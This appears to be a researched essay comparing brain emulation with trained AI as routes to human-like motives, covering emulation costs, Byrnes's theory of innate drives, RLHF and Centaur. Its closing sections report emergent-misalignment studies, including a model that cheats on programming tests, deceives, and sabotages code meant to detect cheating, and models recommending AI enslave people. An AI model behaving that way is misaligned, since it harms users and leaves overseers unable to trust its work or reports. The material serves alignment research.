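Schons says his date for the first human emulation could slip by 20 to 50 years. He budgets about a billion dollars for the first mouse emulation and tens of billions for the first human one, but says the costs could be ten times higher. The higher figure may be more realistic, since he estimates from the cost of a mouse connectome that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion.

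His schedule also depends on success with small animals, so we should be able to tell fairly soon whether he is too optimistic. If nobody has a well-validated emulation of a fly or a larval fish by the mid-2030s, a human emulation by the late 2040s will look very unlikely.

### Whether emulation could arrive in time

Hanson long expected emulation to come before human-level AI. In *How Good 99% Brains?*, he compares the brain to software, in which a small part of the code may use most of the computing resources. Scientists might understand 99 percent of the brain's volume and still lack most of the "code" that makes people versatile. This supports his bet that copying a brain is easier than understanding enough of it to build a substitute. But training a network doesn't require that understanding, and at the current rate of progress it will likely produce human-level AI well before the late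 2040s.

If it does, the choice between the two orders disappears, and emulation can matter only if it follows quickly. Advanced AI would certainly help with tracing neurons and fitting models, but Schons doubts that it would speed up the whole process as much, because many of the slow steps involve handling tissue. To learn how neurons change with experience, researchers might have to grow cells that take one to three months to mature. They would also want to test the full method on mice, since a scan destroys the brain and they couldn't go back to measure a molecule they had missed. Most of these steps have to happen in sequence. Six months would be very fast even with almost unlimited money, and more than a year seems more likely.

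The first emulations would also be expensive workers. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with very simple neurons would take about 20,000 GPUs and would still run slowly. Renting them at $2 per GPU per hour would cost $40,000 an hour, 200 times the rate of a professional who charges $200 an hour. Costs would have to fall a great deal before firms replaced people with emulations, and by then human-level AI would probably be doing the same work for less. This makes Hanson's economy unlikely and undermines Eth's plan for teams of fast emulations to do safety research.

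Emulation could still matter if governments paused the development of more powerful AI for long enough to build it. Funding emulation research now might then help, but only if the pause would otherwise have ended just before emulations were ready. Suppose that a pause has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, that emulations take *T* months to build, and that earlier research saves a small number of months Δ. The chance that the saving makes the difference is about

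h × Δ × exp(−hT)

This chance is greatest when *h* is 1/T, where it equals about 0.37 × Δ/T. If building an emulation takes a year and earlier research saves a month, the chance is at most about 3 percent, assuming there is a pause at all.

A few emulations might also be useful to study, even if they were too slow and expensive to employ. Researchers could change one part of a copied brain at a time and see which changes affected the person's choices, which they can't do with a living volunteer. They can begin interviews and experiments with living people now, but they couldn't trust results from an emulation until it was accurate, and by then people may already have made the most important decisions about designed AI.

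## Human motives without a full copy

A faithful human emulation is probably decades away, but engineers can copy some features of human minds without one. They could copy the brain's learning algorithms and leave out the circuits that determine motives. They can also train a network to imitate what people write, as the makers of language models already do. The first method would probably produce ability without human motives. The second carries over many human attitudes, but further training can change them in unintended ways.

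### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, argues in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) that the brain has two parts with different jobs. One, the learning subsystem, includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain. Genes specify its learning algorithms, but its adjustable parameters start out random, so its first outputs are useless. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly compares the cortex to an artificial network before training.

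The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits come from the genome. Some produce behaviour directly, such as when a mouse flees a dark shape expanding overhead. Others send the rewards and error signals that train the learning subsystem. Byrnes calls the sources of these rewards innate drives. On his account, a squirrel and a person have fairly similar learning algorithms but want different things, because a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a person's rewards social success. Zador's argument that most animal behaviour is innate is compatible with this, since Byrnes places innate behaviour in the steering subsystem.

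In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes gives four lines of evidence for the nearly blank start: general considerations about how brains work, data from newborns, the similarity of different areas of cortex, and a kind of preprocessing that seems to scramble signals at random, so that whatever receives them has to learn what they mean. He isn't sure whether his view is mainstream. One objection is that brains grow and learn at the same time, so the cortex may never be blank. Many psychologists and philosophers also think people have innate mechanisms specialised for language or for understanding other minds, which would require more than a general learning algorithm.

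Newer evidence comes from atlases that sort the mouse brain's cells by the genes they use. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus and brainstem have the most types of neuron. They relate the number of types *T* in a region to its number of neurons *N* by a power law,

T = a × N^b

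where *b* is below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem. If *b* were 0.3, for example, a region with ten times as many neurons would have only about twice as many types. Chen and Macosko infer that evolution enlarges the learning subsystem by repeating a few modules, and the steering subsystem by adding a new kind of cell for each new job.

This is good evidence that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised circuits. It is weaker evidence that the cortex starts nearly blank, because neurons of the same type could still have innate connections. It also does not independently confirm Byrnes's theory, because Chen and Macosko thank him for the idea of the subsystems and for help with the writing. Their review has not passed peer review.

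Experiments that stimulate the steering subsystem provide more direct evidence about motives. Activating particular groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itching or nausea, and electrical stimulation of the human midbrain and hypothalamus has caused despair and shame.

### How innate drives could train compassion

The steering subsystem can't directly read what the cortex has learned. A genome can specify a crude detector for skittering movement, but it can't specify which cortical neurons will later represent the idea of a spider, let alone the idea that a friend is unhappy. Byrnes's theory therefore has to explain how an innate circuit could respond to a learned idea.

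He starts with spiders. A brainstem circuit detects the movement and triggers alarm. A second component, which he calls a short-term predictor, learns which thoughts go with the alarm. In its simplest form, such a predictor would follow the rule

Δw = η × (s − p) × c

where *c* is the activity of a cortical neuron, *w* is that neuron's influence on the prediction, *s* is the actual alarm, *p* is the predicted alarm and η is the learning rate. If certain neurons are always active when a spider appears, their weights grow until *p* matches *s*. After that, merely hearing that there is a spider behind the sofa can set off the alarm.

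The brainstem also controls attention. If someone is daydreaming about a singer when a spider appears, the brainstem forces attention onto the spider. It also keeps η near zero while the person isn't attending to what they see. The predictor therefore links the alarm to spiders rather than to the singer.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* applies the same idea to other people. Detectors for faces and voices switch on a signal that means, roughly, "thinking of another person". This signal briefly makes the cortex ignore the state of its own body. Any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is probably a guess about what the other person feels, and the steering subsystem can treat it as one. It rewards a friend's pleasure and an enemy's suffering, so the same circuit produces compassion and spite.

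Byrnes thinks this circuit also makes people want others to like them. It responds strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is often thinking about you. A drive that rewards you for a friend's pleasure at such moments will often reward you when the friend enjoys thinking about you. He calls this Approval Reward and believes it is central to seeking status and following social norms.

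He is less confident about the more specific parts of the theory. He considers the innate detectors and the predictors well established but describes the social circuits as speculative and oversimplified at best. He doesn't know which neurons carry the "another person" signal, but he suggests finding the brain's innate face detector and testing the cells it connects to. A commenter on *Social drives 2*, his follow-up on Approval Reward, argues that a wish for approval can keep people enforcing a norm once others admire them for it, but doesn't explain why anyone began enforcing it. Sympathy for victims might explain why people first punished theft, but not why they first punished wearing unfashionable clothes.

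### Ability without human motives

If Byrnes is right about the two subsystems, someone who copied only the cortex's learning algorithm would have a powerful learner with no human drives. They would need to supply a reward, and he expects them to base it on whatever they wanted the machine to do, such as increasing the balance of a bank account. This might work until the machine became capable enough to increase the balance by breaking into the bank's computers.

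He cites sociopaths as evidence that intelligence is separate from social motives, since some of them plan skilfully and understand ethics well without caring about it. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, he attributes their condition largely to very weak rewards for approval and sympathy. The example is informal, and sociopaths have most other human drives, such as hunger and curiosity, but it suggests that a mind can be highly capable without the usual concern for other people.

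Copying an adult's cortex, including everything the person had learned, is a less clear case. The person's ideas about fairness and habits of acting on them might guide the copy for a while, but a new reward signal would gradually retrain it. If each experience moved the copy's estimate of an action's reward a tenth of the way towards the new reward, only about a tenth of the original estimate would remain after 22 experiences (0.9²² ≈ 0.10). An emulation of the whole brain would avoid this problem because it would include the hypothalamus and brainstem.

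Even the original drives can go wrong in a new environment. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. As the climate warms, the caribou arrive at the wrong time. People have a drive to eat calorie-rich food, which was useful when such food was scarce. A machine with human drives would have this one too, along with whatever produces spite, and its surroundings would be even less like those in which the drives evolved.

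### The dispute over partial copies

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, builds a general objection to emulation research on the risk that worried Bostrom, that a partial copy would come first. Its author would welcome a true human emulation, since that person could make themselves more intelligent and help protect humanity from dangerous AI. The objection is to what comes first:

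1. An emulation capable of this must contain the algorithms that make people intelligent.
2. Some parts of the brain are much harder to measure than others, so researchers will reproduce some of these algorithms long before they have a whole person.
3. AI developers will take the parts that work and use machine learning to fill the gaps.
4. It is easier to train a component that works well than one that works as a human brain does, so each trained replacement makes the system more capable but less human.

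The essay therefore considers it harmful to solve between 5 and 95 percent of the problem. Its example is an emulation that behaves like a person for 30 seconds, then slowly diverges because its learning rules came from training and not from a brain. Keeping the work secret until the end might avoid the danger, but the author doubts that such a large and difficult project could prevent leaks.

The fly research makes the third step plausible, because the researchers who built FlyGM and the motion-vision network used training to fill gaps in their copies of an animal's brain. The result may be worth little to an AI company, though, since the network with a male fly's wiring still made mistakes when adding small numbers. The essay's argument is about much more advanced partial copies, and nobody knows how useful those would be.

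Some critics of the essay reply that AI companies are already making their systems more capable without help from brains. If so, partial copies would add little danger. But emulations would then have little of the advantage over trained AI that their supporters were counting on. Anyone who expects emulated people to protect humanity from AI has to accept that those people's brains contain something AI developers would want.

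*Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) accepts much of this pessimism. Byrnes thinks anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build a brain-like AI that wasn't an emulation, and that somebody probably would. But he still wants researchers to map brains, so that they understand the steering subsystem before the cortex. If they understood the cortex first, they would have a powerful learning algorithm without knowing how to make it compassionate.

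Byrnes argues that mapping is particularly helpful for understanding the steering subsystem. A connectome of the cortex mainly shows what one animal has learned, and reveals the learning algorithm only indirectly. Researchers have also studied the cortex so heavily that another map would add little. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain many unusual circuits with specific jobs, and a map could show which cells are worth investigating. Byrnes estimates that there are a few thousand cell groups in these regions and thinks researchers characterise about ten more each year, so the work would take centuries at that rate.

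Marblestone and Payne make a similar case to policymakers in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, and point out that existing brain maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward and social behaviour. The forum essay also expresses some sympathy for connectomics that doesn't try to work out the learning algorithm. The two sides therefore mostly agree about projects that aim at full emulation, but disagree about how much risk of speeding up AI is acceptable in return for learning about human drives.

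Byrnes's plan faces practical obstacles. He acknowledges that a connectome would need follow-up experiments and, ideally, data on neuropeptides and their receptors. Human tissue would be best, because human social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees. In 2023 he thought it was not crazy to hope for maps of whole primate brains in the 2020s, but by late 2026 nobody had yet mapped even a whole mouse brain. His circuits are also meant for a learner that meets other people and receives rewards throughout its life, whereas language models learn mostly from text. Byrnes expected language models to stop improving before they could transform the world, and their progress since then makes his plan look less relevant to the AI that people are likely to build first.

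### What text carries over

A language model has nothing like a hypothalamus. Its first stage of training minimises the average of

−log p(next token | preceding text)

which is lowest when the model's probabilities match how people actually continue such a text. Its training text includes sermons, insults, court judgments and advertisements, by writers who want very different things. To predict them all, a model has to use the context to infer what kind of person is writing. Imitation therefore gives it the ability to continue as many different characters would, and doesn't settle which of them it will act like.

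Training on sample answers and rewards then favours some characters over others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer. Its prediction becomes the reward *r*. A common version of the method maximises this reward while penalising departures from the original model, and its ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

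where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the original model gives answer A 70 percent of the time and answer B 30 percent, that B's reward is higher by 0.5, and that β is 0.1. The odds in favour of B increase by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148, so the new model gives answer B about 98 percent of the time. A modest preference among the raters can nearly eliminate a view that was in the majority in the original text.

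*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found a shift of this kind by comparing models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models trained on human feedback moved towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off people. One gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent, so it had also lost most of the disagreement found among real people. Newer models may lean differently, but the formula shows why reward can narrow a range of human views as well as shift it.

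Chen and Macosko contrast this kind of training with evolution. The training comes after the model has learned most of what it can do, while evolution gave animals many drives that check one another. Marblestone and Payne think that training a model's outward behaviour seems to leave its inner drives untouched. That is probably too strong, since experiments show that training a model on a narrow set of answers can change its behaviour in many unrelated situations.

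### Centaur and human choices

Binz and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model meant to copy human choices, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected 160 psychology experiments, such as gambling games and memory tests, in which over 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. They described each experiment in words and trained Meta's Llama 3.1 to predict what each participant chose. Training changed only added parameters, equal to about 0.15 percent of the model's size.

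Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialised models did in all but one of the experiments the team compared. Its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models. Centaur therefore typically assigned a probability of about 64 percent (e^−0.44) to the choice a person made, while the specialised models assigned about 57 percent. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's cover story or added a third option to a two-option game.

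That is impressive prediction, but it doesn't show that Centaur chooses for human reasons. According to a report in *Science*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers found that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people typically manage about seven. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in several tasks with an order always to choose the letter J. A cooperative person would have obeyed, but Centaur went on predicting the choices of people who had read the original instructions. It had evidently learned patterns in the sequences of choices, which it could follow without understanding the task.

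Centaur is therefore a functional copy of human behaviour, much as Wang and colleagues' network is a functional copy of the mouse visual cortex. It can predict that a person will take a gamble without containing anything that makes winning attractive.

### Narrow training, broad changes

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers recommended that AI enslave people.

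A control experiment suggests that the apparent intention behind the insecure code mattered, not just the code itself. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code to use in a security class, training on the same code produced almost no hostile answers. *Nature* published an extended version of the study in January 2026, in which a newer model, GPT-4.1, gave misaligned answers about half the time.

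One explanation is that the model has learned many characters from text, and the training examples make one of them more likely. Someone who secretly hands over dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), supports this explanation. They found a pattern of internal activity that was strongest in text by morally dubious characters, and increasing it made a model misbehave. Training on a few hundred good examples restored the model's usual conduct.

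Later work explains why the change spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues managed to train models to give bad advice on one subject only, but they had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training settled on general misalignment, which fitted the examples more efficiently and was more stable.

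Harmless training examples can also change a model's behavior broadly. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

These researchers deliberately chose unusual training data. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) came closer to ordinary development in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning on real training tasks where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more willing to deceive and sabotage. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to weaken the code 12 percent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in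 this setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. As with the security class, the effect of the same acts depended on what they implied about the character performing them.

### Behaviour and structure under new conditions

Copying behaviour is the less reliable way to preserve values when conditions change, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. Suppose one person returns lost wallets out of sympathy for the owners, and another does it for fear of cameras. A model trained only on their actions would have no basis for telling them apart or predicting what either would do where there are no cameras. Training on their explanations would help, but people sometimes misreport or misunderstand their own motives.

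A faithful copy of the first person's brain would include whatever produces the sympathy, so it should return the wallet in both places. It would still go wrong where the person would, just as a drive for calorie-rich food goes wrong in a supermarket. It would also be less reliable in conditions no person has faced, such as running a thousand times faster than everyone else.

These advantages depend on copying the parts of the brain that produce motives. A copied cortex with a new reward would probably carry human values less well than a language model does, since a language model at least learns from a large record of people acting on their values. Nobody has a faithful copy of a human brain, so developers can choose only between kinds of training.

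Developers also have to judge a trained model mostly by its behaviour, which is difficult when they have trained it to behave well on similar tests. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model standard safety training based on human feedback, it behaved well in ordinary conversations but remained misaligned on longer tasks with tools.
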